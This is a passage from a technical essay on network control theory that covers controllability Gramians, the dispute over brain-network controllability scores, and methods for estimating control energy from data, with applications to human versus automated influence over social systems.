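| 2 | 0.43 | 0.449 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.480 | 0.183 |

Disagreement about the most central person, person 2, caused the smallest shift, and disagreement about the least central caused the largest. This is probably because the players' inputs act least strongly on person 2. The shifts differ by only about 9 per cent and come from one invented network, so the example shows only that centrality can mislead. Still, finding where a conflict between controllers will do most damage requires knowing where their inputs enter as well as who influences whom.

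The timing of reactions also affects stability. In another example, three players with identical influence respond simultaneously to one another's previous inputs. If opinions were fixed, these responses would settle down for any penalty above 3. Because opinions also change, the system is stable only if the penalty is above 7.5. With a penalty of 6, deviations eventually grow by about 22 per cent per step, but they shrink by almost half per step if the players take turns. Automated controllers that are each well behaved alone can therefore destabilise a network together, and a low energy requirement in an unstable network does not give anyone reliable control.

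Controllers can also change where they act. *Sparse One-Step-Ahead Optimal Control of Time-Varying Affine Opinion Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) lets each player choose a few people to target at every step. Finding the best choice takes little computing, because the player only has to sort people by the gap between their expected opinion and the desired one, then compare groups taken from the two ends of the list. A stable combination of choices exists at each step, but nobody has shown that repeated play converges. Because the targets depend on current opinions, the automated input matrix B_m varies with the state, and the software no longer has a single Gramian to compare with the human one.

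## What brain-network research shows about these measures

Neuroscientists have applied Gramian measures to maps of the brain's wiring since about 2014. This is probably the longest trial of the measures on a system that nobody designed. Like a society, a brain is large, nonlinear and only partly mapped. Researchers hope to use the measures to guide treatments such as electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy (Tang and Bassett, 2018, *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks*). They still disagree about what the scores mean, and their dispute shows which mistakes a social application could repeat.

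### From a brain scan to a dynamics matrix

Diffusion imaging records how water moves in the brain. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so software can trace likely fibre routes, called streamlines, from the scan. Researchers divide the brain into regions, count the streamlines between each pair, and use the table of counts as A. Each region is a node, its state is its level of activity, and two regions influence each other in proportion to the number of streamlines between them.

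The scans don't show which way a fibre carries signals, so A is symmetric. This matters because the energy needed to steer a stable symmetric network from a few driver nodes grows exponentially with the network's size, which isn't true of some directed networks.

With raw counts in A, activity would grow at every step, so researchers first scale the matrix down. *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans* uses a common rule, dividing A by one plus its largest singular value. In a symmetric network, that singular value equals the size of the largest eigenvalue, so every mode shrinks after the division. *Controllability of structural brain networks* (Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues, 2015), which made the approach widely known, describes dividing by the mean link weight instead. That alone can't make every mode shrink, because it leaves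 the largest eigenvalue at or above the average number of links per region, which exceeds 1 in any connected network of three or more regions. The team presumably used a stronger rule in the calculation.

### Two scores for a single region

Average controllability is the trace of the Gramian when region i is the only driver node and the horizon is unlimited. For a symmetric A it is

tr(W_i) = Σ_j v_ij² / (1 − λ_j²),

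where λ_j is the j-th eigenvalue of A and v_ij is region i's entry in the matching eigenvector, scaled to length one. Modal controllability turns the weighting round, so that modes that fade quickly count most:

φ_i = Σ_j (1 − λ_j²) v_ij².

*Metabolic syndrome severity and the energetic cost of brain network transitions* gives both formulas. It describes high modal controllability as influence over slow, persistent modes, but its formula gives those modes the least weight.

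Gu and colleagues interpret high average controllability as the ability to move the brain into many easily reached states, and high modal controllability as the ability to move it into hard-to-reach ones. The name "average controllability" comes from the average energy, tr(W⁻¹). Gu and colleagues used tr(W) instead because W was too close to singular to invert, and argued that the two traces are inversely proportional. In general, tr(W) gives only a lower bound on the average energy. Karrer and colleagues accept in *A practical guide to methodological considerations* that tr(W) measures how strongly a network amplifies and spreads an input, not how hard the network is to steer.

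A network of three regions shows the difference. Region 1 is a hub with 300 streamlines to region 2 and 400 to region 3, and no streamlines join regions 2 and 3. Counted in hundreds of streamlines, the link weights are 3 and 4, and the eigenvalues are 5, 0 and −5. Dividing the weights by 1 plus the largest eigenvalue, which is 6, gives link weights of 0.5 and 0.667 and eigenvalues of 0.833, 0 and −0.833.

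| Driver region | Strength (hundreds of streamlines) | Average controllability | Modal controllability | Worst-case energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hub) | 7 | 3.27 | 0.31 | infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 2.45 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 0.75 | 5.4 |

The hub has the highest average controllability, yet it is the only region that cannot control the network, because its input moves the other two regions in a fixed proportion. Both scores also rank the regions exactly by strength, the total weight of a region's links (often called weighted degree).

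A little algebra shows why. For a symmetric matrix, Σ_j λ_j² v_ij² is the i-th diagonal entry of A², which is the sum of the squared weights of region i's links. Modal controllability is therefore

φ_i = 1 − (sum of squared link weights of region i).

A region's modal controllability is 1 minus the sum of its squared link weights, so it depends only on the region's own links, apart from a scaling that all regions share. A region with no links would score 1, the maximum, although an input there could not move any other region. Average controllability is 1 plus the same sum of squares, plus terms for signals that leave the region and return by longer routes. These later terms contain information about the wider network, but the first term after the 1 again reflects the region's own links.

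### The claim about brain systems

Gu and colleagues scanned eight healthy adults three times each and divided each brain into 234 regions. They repeated the analysis on scans of 85 other adults and on a map of macaque brain connections that other researchers had compiled from tracer injections. Both scores followed strength closely in all three:

| Data | Regions | Average controllability and strength | Modal controllability and strength |
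|---|---|---|---|
| 8 adults | 234 | 0.91 | −0.99 |
| 85 adults | 234 | 0.88 | −0.99 |
| Macaque | 95 | 0.90 | −0.99 |

These are correlations between rankings of the regions, averaged over people in the human data. The scores were reliable from one scan to the next and were distributed similarly across the brain whether the researchers used 83 regions or 1,015.

The study's main claim links the scores to brain systems already identified from activity at rest. Gu and colleagues took the 30 regions with the highest values of each score and corrected for system size. About 30 per cent of the regions with high average controllability lay in the default mode system, which is most active when a person is resting. They suggest that the brain can easily move from rest to many other states. About 32 per cent of the regions with high modal controllability lay in two systems involved in demanding tasks.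 An even spread over the eight systems would put 12.5 per cent of the regions in one system and 25 per cent in two, so the first result is a clear excess and the second a modest one.

A third score, boundary controllability, is high for regions that lie between communities of the network. It was almost unrelated to strength (a correlation of 0.13), and 34 per cent of the highest-scoring regions were in the two attention systems. Later researchers have used it much less than the other two scores.

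### Can one region control the whole brain?

Gu and colleagues calculated the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian for every region and found that it was always above zero, with a mean of 2.5 × 10^(−23). They concluded that any single region can control the brain in theory, but hardly in practice. In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) repeated the calculation on four public collections of brain networks with 66 to 264 regions. They found smallest eigenvalues that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and concluded that the calculation doesn't establish that a single region can control the brain.

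Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019), in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, replied that such calculations are too sensitive to rounding to settle the matter, and that the negative eigenvalues in their critics' results must be errors because a Gramian cannot have negative eigenvalues. They are right, but the same argument invalidates the original study's numerical evidence. The largest eigenvalues in that study were at least 1, so 16-digit arithmetic gives a rounding error of around 10^(−16), millions of times larger than the smallest eigenvalues it reported. Gu and colleagues had themselves found that these small values were not reproducible across scanning sessions.

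Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) make a weaker argument in *Brain Controllability*. They say that the original study must also have found negative eigenvalues because its standard deviation (4.8 × 10^(−23)) was larger than its mean. But a set of positive numbers can have a standard deviation larger than its mean. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6.

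The better evidence for single-region control is a proof that doesn't use the Gramian. *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* (Menara, Gu and colleagues, 2017) shows from the pattern of links alone that brain networks are controllable from one region for almost all link weights. Pasqualetti and colleagues say that the result holds for every region. Suweis and colleagues object that the proof covers one specific network and one specific region, and that nobody had checked all the regions and data sets in the original study. Researchers do have to check the pattern of links for each network and region, since the hub in the three-region example can't control its network whatever the weights are.

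Tu and colleagues had also pointed to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has been mapped precisely, including the direction of each link. By the matching method, controlling the worm's network requires inputs at about 7 per cent of its nodes. Pasqualetti and colleagues replied that simpler networks need more driver nodes, since a network without links needs an input at every node and one with all possible links needs only one input. Suweis and colleagues answered that the worm and human networks have almost the same share of possible links, 7.2 and 7.7 per cent respectively. Density therefore can't explain the difference, and they suggest that the direction of the links matters.

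The two sides largely agree about energy. An eigenvalue of 10^(−23) would mean a worst-case energy of 10^23, and Pasqualetti and colleagues note that the original study had already described such control as extremely hard. Suweis and colleagues add that inputs this large would take the brain far outside the range in which a linear model holds, so control in the model may be no evidence that the brain can be controlled.

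Tu and colleagues also added driver regions one by one until their calculation showed that the network was controllable. This took 29 to 31 of 110 regions in one data set and 16 to 25 per cent of regions in the others. Pasqualetti and colleagues reply that these figures reflect an arbitrary energy limit, not the true minimum. They are probably right, but the practical threshold is still useful. In Karrer and colleagues' calculations, the numerical error became acceptably small only when about 28 to 30 per cent of regions received inputs.

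*Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2023) reduces the control required by projecting the state of 214 regions onto a few broad patterns of activity. The calculated smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was above zero for control from every region only when there were about five patterns or fewer.

Both scores are defined for any stable network, controllable or not, so neither strictly depends on how this dispute is resolved. Suweis and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that all the original conclusions depend on single-region control. However, interpreting a high score as an ability to steer the whole brain does depend on it.

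### Brains compared with random networks

A null network keeps some features of a real network and randomises the rest, to test whether a result depends on the real wiring. Tu and colleagues shuffled the links of their brain networks and found the same relations between the two scores and strength. The algebra above explains this result, because modal controllability falls as the sum of squared link weights rises in any symmetric network. The correlation with strength is therefore not specific to brains, but testing this relation alone cannot show that the brain's wiring is unimportant.

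Tu and colleagues' second test addresses the claim about brain systems more directly. In one data set, they compared each system's share of the 30 highest-scoring regions with its share in random networks where every region kept the same number of links. The correlation between the shares was 0.7, so the number of links accounts for about half of the variation between systems. Tu and colleagues conclude that the systems have no specific control roles. That conclusion is too strong, because the test compares so few systems and leaves half of the variation unexplained.

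Pasqualetti and colleagues responded by comparing 30 brain networks with 100 networks from each of several random models, all with 128 nodes. When they plotted average, modal and boundary controllability together, the brain networks formed a separate cluster. The team had drawn the link weights of every network from one distribution typical of brain scans. Suweis and colleagues call this unusual, because standard null networks keep the real network's weights and move only the links.

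To show how much the weights matter, Suweis and colleagues generated three kinds of random network with 100 nodes. The three kinds had clearly different scores with one distribution of weights and overlapping scores with another. But they normalised the weights only in the second case, so the distribution may not be the only cause. The plots show that the choice of weights can create or hide a difference, which weakens the reply. They include no brain networks, so they don't show that brains score like random networks.

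Karrer and colleagues used a more informative design, comparing brains with null networks that kept progressively more of the real structure, which shows how much simple features explain. They measured how unequal the energies along different axes are when every region receives an input. The energies were more equal in brains than in networks that kept only the regions' strengths or only the tendency of nearby regions to have strong links. Networks that kept both features came closer to the brain's values, but a difference remained.

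### What the scores add to strength

The reply does not answer the objection that average controllability could correlate with a region's response to stimulation only because both correlate with the region's strength. If average controllability has a correlation of 0.91 with strength, strength alone accounts for 83 per cent of its variation. The figure for modal controllability is 98 per cent. Suppose a region's response has a correlation of 0.33 with its strength and depends on nothing else in the network. Average controllability would then have a correlation of about 0.30 with the response, and a researcher who tested only that score could mistake this for evidence about control.

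Suweis and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include simpler network measures in the same analysis and check whether controllability still predicts anything. In their reply, Pasqualetti and colleagues cite studies in which controllability differed with age and cognitive ability across 882 people, and after mild brain injury. They do not say whether a simpler measure such as strength would have shown the same differences.

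### Modelling choices that change the answer

Karrer and colleagues scanned ten healthy adults in unusual detail, divided each brain into 233 regions and recalculated the scores under different modelling choices. For each pair of choices they checked whether the same people, and the same regions, still had high scores. The lowest correlations they found were:

| Choices compared | Average controllability: people | Average controllability: regions | Modal controllability: people | Modal controllability: regions | Minimum energy: people | Minimum energy: regions |
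|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete or continuous time | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Short or long horizon | −0.56 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.28 | −0.71 |
| Weak or strong normalisation | −0.19 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The rankings of regions by the two scores hardly change with the horizon, as one would expect if strength largely determines the scores. The rankings of people are much less stable. Someone with a high average controllability at one horizon could have a low one at another, although these correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten people. Comparing two societies, or one society in two different years, is more like comparing people than comparing regions within one brain.

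The table shows the energy needed to move from activity in the default mode system to activity in six other systems, with inputs to every region. Although average controllability is named after average energy, it correlated only weakly with the energies of these particular moves (−0.29 to −0.03).

The effect of normalisation also depends on the units used to count links. The usual rule adds 1 to the largest eigenvalue, and that 1 matters less when the eigenvalue is large. In the three-region example, counting single streamlines instead of hundreds raises the largest eigenvalue from 5 to 500. The slowest modes then keep 99.8 per cent of their size at each step instead of 83 per cent, and the hub's average controllability rises from 3.27 to 251. Karrer and colleagues suggest adding a fixed share of the largest eigenvalue, such as 1 per cent, which removes the dependence on units. They also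 recommend repeating an analysis with several horizons and in both discrete and continuous time unless there is a good reason to prefer one.

### Choosing several driver regions

Scores for single regions don't show which regions work well together. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* cites a 2024 study by Alizadeh Darbandi, Fornito and Ghasemi, which found that driver regions spread across the brain outperform a cluster of hubs. Neighbouring hubs influence much the same regions and leave distant ones hard to steer.

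The 2026 study compares two ways of choosing one to five driver regions in the brain networks of 70 people. One takes the regions with the greatest strength, and the other takes those in the most persistent loops in the network. The average energies differed by only about 0.2 per cent, but the loop-based sets had participation ratios about one higher and condition numbers three to four times lower. The study concludes that the choice of regions affects which directions are easy to steer in, even if it hardly affects the average energy.

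The energies may be nearly equal because of the method. Before inverting the Gramian, the researchers added 10^(−5) to every eigenvalue to keep the calculation stable. With so few driver regions, most eigenvalues are probably far smaller than this, so each contributes about 100,000 to the total energy whatever its true size. The total would then depend mainly on how many eigenvalues are this small. One more or one fewer would change it by about 1.5 per cent in a network of 68 regions, 0.9 per cent with 114 and 0.5 per cent with 219. When the researchers compared many possible driver sets, the spread of the middle half of the energies was similar, at 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 per cent.

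They report that the energies stay just as close together with other floors, but any floor has this effect. Without a floor, rounding errors would determine the smallest eigenvalues. The floor also fixes the denominator of the condition number, so a lower condition number here mainly means that the largest eigenvalue is smaller. The loop-based sets may look more even partly because they push less strongly in the easiest direction.

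The result also depends on normalisation. When the researchers made activity fade much faster but kept the unlimited horizon, the loop-based sets had the higher effective rank (a measure similar to the participation ratio) in only 4 of 70 people at the finest scale. With short horizons, the advantage returned in all 70.

Differences were larger for particular targets. The loop-based sets needed up to 10 per cent less energy to activate the visual areas at the back of the brain, where many of their driver regions lay. Many of the strength-based sets' driver regions lay in the association areas, which combine information from several senses, and these sets needed up to about 8 per cent less energy to activate those areas.

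### Tests against real stimulation

All these comparisons are made within the model. A stronger test is to stimulate a region and see whether the brain responds as the model predicts. Researchers disagree about how well the model has predicted these responses. Karrer and colleagues cite *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans* and another study of electrical stimulation as evidence that the theory helps predict them. *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* reports "limited success" in predicting the outcomes of stimulation experiments, and states that researchers have mostly used the scores to describe brain networks.

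A 2018 study concluded that a region's controllability influences how magnetic stimulation affects performance on language tasks. Suweis and colleagues doubt that single-region control explains this result, since it would take far more energy than any stimulator supplies. A region's strength, or its ability to spread a modest input, could produce the same result.

The 2026 study of loops includes no stimulation data or recordings of brain activity, and it describes a test against such data as a necessary next step. It also describes the basic question of whether the scores measure control or merely summarise the wiring as unresolved.

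### What a social application would have to test

The objections about strength and scaling also apply to social research that uses average controllability, such as Kuskova and colleagues' work on democracy and economic data.

A study of who steers a market or a social network would need to compare each Gramian score with a simple baseline, such as a firm's market share or an account's number of followers. If both measures give the same ranking, the baseline is preferable because it is easier to obtain and check. The Gramian's extra assumptions are justified only if it predicts something the baseline misses, such as the influence of a small supplier whose prices many larger firms copy.

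Researchers could use null networks to test whether the particular pattern of links matters. They would rewire the network many times, keeping each participant's total influence and the actual link weights, and recalculate the human and automated Gramians each time. If people's share of the capacity to move rents stays at 1 per cent in nearly every rewired network, the participants' total influence explains the low share, and the pattern of links adds nothing to the explanation.

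Neither check shows that the model describes the real system. Testing that requires interventions with known timing, such as a platform experiment or a rule that takes effect in some cities before others. Researchers would first publish the predicted response, including which variables should move and by how much, then compare it with the actual response and the baseline's prediction. Past correlations are a weaker test because a common cause can move two variables together even if neither influences the other.

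Interventions by people matter most for a comparison with software. A model fitted mainly to periods when automated systems were active and people were passive could predict prices well but still have the wrong entries in B_h. Its human Gramian would then also be wrong, and the error would show only when people intervened.

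## Estimating Gramians from data and for nonlinear systems

Every calculation so far required a linear system with known matrices A and B, but a real economy or polity is not such a system. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the Gramian from recorded behaviour, by deliberately shocking the system, observing its spontaneous fluctuations, or combining the results of past experiments.

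### Shocking the system and recording the response

The empirical Gramian comes from Lall, Marsden and Glavaški (2002), in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction*. They wanted to replace large nonlinear models with smaller ones that respond to inputs in nearly the same way, using data from simulations or experiments. Himpe (2016), in *emgr*, the description of a software toolbox, sets out the method as an algorithm. Slightly simplified, it is:

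1. Start the system at a steady state and choose several shock sizes, positive and negative.
2. Apply a brief shock of size c to one input and record the state until it settles.
3. Subtract the steady state, or the average over the recording, from every recorded state.
4. Multiply each remaining column of numbers by its own transpose, add up the resulting matrices over time and divide by c².
5. Repeat for every input and shock size, then add the results over the inputs and average them over the sizes.

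For a linear system this gives the ordinary Gramian. In the two-node network, the states recorded after a unit push on node 1 are the columns B and AB, whose outer products sum to W.

In step 3, subtracting the time average gives the exact Gramian for a stable linear system only in the limit of a long recording, though Himpe states the result without this condition. For a variable that decays at rate 1, a recording of five time units gives 0.30 if one subtracts the average and 0.50, the correct value, if one subtracts the steady state.

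In a nonlinear system, the result also depends on the size of the shock. The table compares three variables that behave identically near zero, where each has a Gramian of 0.5. The second resists large departures more strongly than small ones. The third has two stable values, 0 and 2, with a threshold at 1.

| Shock size | dx/dt = −x | dx/dt = −x − x³ | dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 − x/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
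| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | grows without limit |

For the second variable, the entries equal ln(1 + c²)/(2c²). For the third, a shock of 1.5 carries the variable past its threshold and it settles at 2, so its distance from the old steady state adds to the total for as long as the recording lasts. Subtracting the average of a long recording, rather than the old steady state, gives 0.10, because the variable soon settles close to that average. A shock that permanently changed the system then counts as less effective than a tiny one whose effect soon faded.

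Averaging over shock sizes therefore summarises how the system responds within a chosen range. *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems* (2016) presents this as an advantage over linearising the model, which describes the system only near one operating point. Kawano and Scherpen (2019), in *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction*, go further and calculate Gramians along a whole trajectory. Himpe's toolbox shocks one input at a time, so it misses cases where two inputs reinforce each other, such as a subsidy that works only alongside a change in zoning law.

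After a decade of work on the method, Himpe concludes in *emgr* (2022) that it "typically gives an acceptable approximate answer". That experience comes largely from model reduction, where engineers keep the directions that respond strongly and discard the rest, so an error in a small eigenvalue does little harm. Such an error matters much more when calculating worst-case energy, which depends entirely on the smallest eigenvalue.

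### Reading the Gramian from noise

Nobody can shock a national economy at will, but economies fluctuate constantly without deliberate shocks. For linear systems these fluctuations can contain the same information. Suppose that random noise enters through the input channels:

dx/dt = Ax + Bw,

where w is white noise, which is unpredictable from one moment to the next, with intensity one in every channel. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the state. Over a short time h, the dynamics change x to about (I + hA)x, and the noise adds a random push with covariance hBB′. The covariance therefore changes by about h(AΣ + ΣA′ + BB′). Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, Σ no longer changes, so

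AΣ + ΣA′ + BB′ = 0.

This is the Lyapunov equation, and the infinite-horizon Gramian W satisfies it too. The matrix M(t) = e^(At)BB′e^(A′t) has time derivative AM + MA′. Since M starts at BB′ and decays to zero, integrating the derivative from zero to infinity gives AW + WA′ = −BB′. For a stable system this equation has only one solution, so Σ = W.

Kashima (2016), in *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics*, extended the result to nonlinear systems. Let E(x) be the least expected energy needed to bring the system to x at a given time, when the input can react to the state and noise of intensity ν continues throughout. Kashima proved that if nobody steers the system, the probability density of finding it at x at that time is proportional to

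exp(−E(x)/(2ν)).

States that the system rarely visits by chance are therefore the ones that take a lot of energy to reach. Kashima defines a nonlinear Gramian as the average of xx′ under this density, which is the covariance of the recorded fluctuations if they centre on zero. An analyst can calculate it without a model. This also gives noise an advantage over the brief shocks used for the empirical Gramian, whose use in nonlinear systems Kashima says has no theoretical basis.

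The theorem requires the noise to enter through the same channels as the inputs, in the same proportions. Most social data violate this condition. In the two-node network, people can push only node 1, and moving node 2 alone takes 42.2 units of energy if there is no deadline. If noise of equal strength also hits node 2 directly, the covariance matrix is

Σ = [1.333 0.089; 0.089 1.363].

An analyst who mistook Σ for the human Gramian would calculate an energy of 0.74, which is too low by a factor of 57. Rents can fluctuate widely because of interest rates and migration and still be hard for tenants to change.

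If the noise strength is unknown, the covariance of a linear system shows only the relative ease of steering in different directions. In a nonlinear system, stronger noise can also change which directions are easy. Kashima simulated four coupled model neurons that all received the same input, with strong links within two pairs and a weak link between the pairs. The pairs stayed out of step for a long time under weak noise, but all four neurons soon moved together when the noise amplitude was ten times larger. Keeping the pairs apart had therefore become one of the directions that require a lot of energy.

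If software reacts to the state while the data are being collected, the covariance of the fluctuations reflects the combined dynamics A + B_mK. That combined matrix is the right one for people who have to steer against the software, but only until an update changes K.

### Finding the cheapest input without a model

*Data-Driven Control of Complex Networks* (Baggio, Bassett and Pasqualetti, 2020) calculates minimum-energy inputs directly from recorded experiments. In a linear system that starts at zero, a weighted sum of past inputs produces the same weighted sum of past results. The method therefore finds the weighted sum of past inputs that reaches the target with the least energy.

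For the two-node network with a horizon of two steps, two experiments are enough to calculate the inputs that reach a target without using A or B. Inputs of 1 and then 1 take the network to (1.5, 0.1), and inputs of 1 and then −1 take it to (−0.5, 0.1). To reach (0, 1), we add 2.5 times the first experiment to 7.5 times the second, which gives inputs of 10 and then −5. The Gramian formula gives the same inputs.

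Each experiment's inputs form a column of a matrix U, and its final outcomes form the corresponding column of Y. Multiplying Y by the pseudoinverse of U (a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square) gives an estimate of the matrix M = [B, AB, …], and MM′ is the Gramian. With m inputs and T steps, mT independent experiments determine the optimal input exactly. If only p outcomes matter, p experiments are enough to reach any target, but usually with more energy than necessary.

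These counts assume perfect measurements and a system that returns to zero before each experiment. Baggio and colleagues also allow one uninterrupted history, cut into segments with known starting states. For n state variables, mT + n independent segments are enough. A national economy with 50 state variables, ten policy inputs and a horizon of 20 quarters would need 250 segments. Even with maximum overlap, recording them would take 67 years, during which the measurements would have to be free of noise and the economy would have to keep working the same way.

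With no noise in the simulated data, the direct method was far more accurate than first estimating A and B and then calculating the input, because it accumulated less rounding error. For large, dense networks, the two-step method missed its target by up to about 100 units. With noisy data, the direct formulas typically do not converge to the right input even with unlimited experiments, unless the analyst knows the noise variance and corrects for it. Baggio and colleagues give no guarantee for a finite amount of noisy data.

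They also tested the method on a nonlinear model of the New England power grid after a fault had knocked the generators out of step. They used 4,000 simulated experiments near the normal operating point to calculate a tenth-of-a-second correction, which brought the generators close enough to their normal state for the grid to recover. On brain scans, the direct method's errors matched those of a fitted linear model for the easiest targets but were larger for the hardest.

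More recent methods relax some of these requirements. Umezu and Sato (2025), in *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems*, calculate Gramians for systems whose links change over time, using recordings made without any input. At each moment, they find the weighted sum of recorded states that equals a unit push on one node. Applying the same weights to the final states gives the effect that push would have had by the end. This requires at least as many recordings as there are nodes, with starting states that span every direction. In a ten-node test, the Gramians were very accurate with ten or more noise-free recordings and badly wrong with nine or fewer. When the links change over time, they must also change in the same way in every recording, so an analyst of housing markets would need data from many cities with the same evolving dynamics, not many years of data from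 one city.

*Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025) derives a stabilising feedback rule from one noisy recording, without identifying a model, and tests it in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a car suspension. The rule doesn't measure how much energy it takes to reach each target. *Operator-based data embedding for data-driven control of continuous-time systems from noisy data* (2026) fills the gaps between measurements with straight lines and treats the resulting error as noise. It derives a limit on this error that depends on the longest gap and on how fast the system can change between measurements, so the analyst needs some prior bounds on the system. For example, monthly rent data would leave a large error if pricing software changes rents every day.

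### Hard directions are also hard to measure

The smallest eigenvalues of the Gramian are the hardest to estimate. For example, suppose M for the two-node network is estimated from two experiments with unit pushes, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. Squared errors don't cancel, so the average estimate of the Gramian is W with 0.02 added to each diagonal entry. This raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.008 to 0.028, and the worst-case energy calculated from the average estimate falls from 125 to 36.

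The distortion is much worse in larger networks. In the halving chain of twenty nodes, errors of 0.001 add 0.00002 to every eigenvalue of the average estimate, so the worst-case energy appears to be about 50,000 instead of 2.7 × 10^11. Measurement noise makes nearly unreachable states look attainable, as does the floor that *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* adds on purpose.

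Repeating the experiments reduces the error but can take a lot of energy. A unit push on the first node of that chain moves the last node by about two millionths. If each measurement has an error of 0.01, the standard error shrinks to the size of the effect only after 27 million repetitions. Together, these pushes use 27 million units of energy, exactly the energy needed to move the last node by 0.01. Fewer, larger pushes require the same total energy. Experiments generally can't measure an input's influence on a variable when the input is too weak to steer it.

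Yan and colleagues describe a related symmetry between control and observation. If analysts measure an undirected network only at its driver nodes, with noise of variance one, the variance of their estimate of the initial state in any direction equals the control energy in that direction. The least controllable direction is therefore also the least observable.

Choosing inputs carefully can help within these limits. *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) bounds the amount of data needed to learn A in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of two Gramians, one for the background noise and one for the experimenter's inputs. The method first spreads inputs evenly over all channels to get an initial estimate of A, then uses that estimate to choose inputs that raise this eigenvalue.

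### Inputs that respond to the state

Governments and companies choose their inputs in response to events, so a correlation between input and outcome can be badly misleading. Suppose one unit of tighter rent control lowers rents by one unit, and a city tightens by 0.8 units for every unit it expects rents to rise. Rents then still rise by 0.2 units each time the city tightens by 0.8, so a regression would estimate that a unit of tightening raises rents by 0.25 units.

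Because the Gramian squares the estimated effect, it removes the error in sign but not the error in size. Moving rents by one unit in one step appears to take 16 units of energy instead of 1. A controller can appear weaker in the data the better it already works. If a city completely offset every expected rise, rents would not change, and the city would appear to have no influence.

The algebra of least squares shows where the error comes from. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) writes the error in the estimated responses as

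vU′(UU′)⁻¹,

where v contains the disturbances and U the inputs. If the inputs are random, the product vU′ averages out relative to UU′ as data accumulate. If the inputs react to the disturbances, it doesn't, and collecting more data only makes the wrong answer more precise.

The remedy is variation in the inputs that is unrelated to the state, such as a lottery for housing vouchers or a court ruling whose timing nobody expected. In the rent example, if the city also adjusted its rules by a small random amount each month, comparing rents against only the random adjustments would recover the true effect.

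Companies can randomise their own software's behaviour for some users far more easily than anyone can randomise laws or elections. Researchers may therefore estimate the automated matrix B_m from good experiments but the human matrix B_h from confounded historical data. In the rent example, this would make the human side look 16 times weaker than it is, which could be mistaken for evidence of disempowerment.

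### Thresholds, and a test on nonlinear networks

Even a perfectly estimated local Gramian contains no information about thresholds. The third variable in the table above has stable values at 0 and 2, and a Gramian of 0.5 near zero. Given enough time, half a unit of energy is enough to bring it from 0 to the threshold at 1, and after a negligible further push it moves to 2 by itself and stays there. The linear formula instead gives 8 units of energy to reach 2 and another 4 per unit of time to stay there. The linear model also implies that the variable would return to 0 without control energy, but returning takes another half unit.

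Fluctuations would reveal the threshold only if they were large enough to cross it. With noise of intensity 0.01, this variable would cross it on average once every several hundred billion time units. Decades of calm data on a banking system could likewise fit a linear model and show no sign that a run is possible.

Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, examined the use of linear theory on systems with such tipping points. They used 43 real plant-pollinator networks and two parts of a yeast gene network, with 60 and 81 genes. In their nonlinear model of the ecological networks, all species collapse when the benefit they give one another becomes too small. They held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance and raised the benefit until the whole system recovered. The earlier it recovered, the more important they considered that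 species. They ranked the genes in a similar way.

They then treated each network as linear and calculated how often each node appeared in a smallest possible set of driver nodes. One network had about 10^12 such sets, so they sampled 1,000 at random. The two rankings were negatively correlated in most networks. Well-connected species were usually best at restoring the nonlinear system, but the smallest driver sets tended to exclude them. In the larger part of the gene network, several genes could not restore the system but appeared in more than 80 per cent of the driver sets.

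This is strong evidence against using membership of a smallest driver set as a guide to restoring a collapsed system. It is much weaker evidence about control energy, because the linear ranking did not use the Gramian. Jiang and Lai briefly dismiss Gramian measures because these depend on the choice of driver set. That objection doesn't apply to scores for single nodes, such as average controllability, which tends to be highest for well-connected nodes and so might have agreed with the nonlinear ranking. Restoring a collapsed system also requires reaching only one particular state, whereas controllability requires being able to reach every state.

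No direct reply to Jiang and Lai seems to have appeared. The closest later test, *Applications of optimal nonlinear control to a whole-brain network of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators* (2021), compares Gramian-based scores with optimal inputs for a nonlinear model. The most efficient way to switch the model from one stable state to another was to act on hubs with high average controllability, as linear theory would suggest. But the linear scores added nothing beyond the sum of each node's link weights, and intuitions based on them could mislead. The best nodes to act on also changed with the current state, the task and the amount of noise.

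## What squared effort means for votes, money and attention

All these energy figures, exact or estimated, are sums of squared inputs. A squared vote or a squared hour of attention has no physical meaning, so a social application needs another reason for squaring.

### Reasons for squaring

Summers and Lygeros measure effort by the square of the input because every real actuator (a device, such as a motor, that applies the input) has limited energy. A sum of squares is also easy to minimise, and the plan that uses the least energy has an explicit formula in which a target twice as far away takes exactly twice every input. Squaring also penalises large inputs. Supplying a total push of 10 in ten equal steps takes 10 units of energy, while supplying it all at once takes 100. If effort were proportional to the input, both plans would take 10 units.

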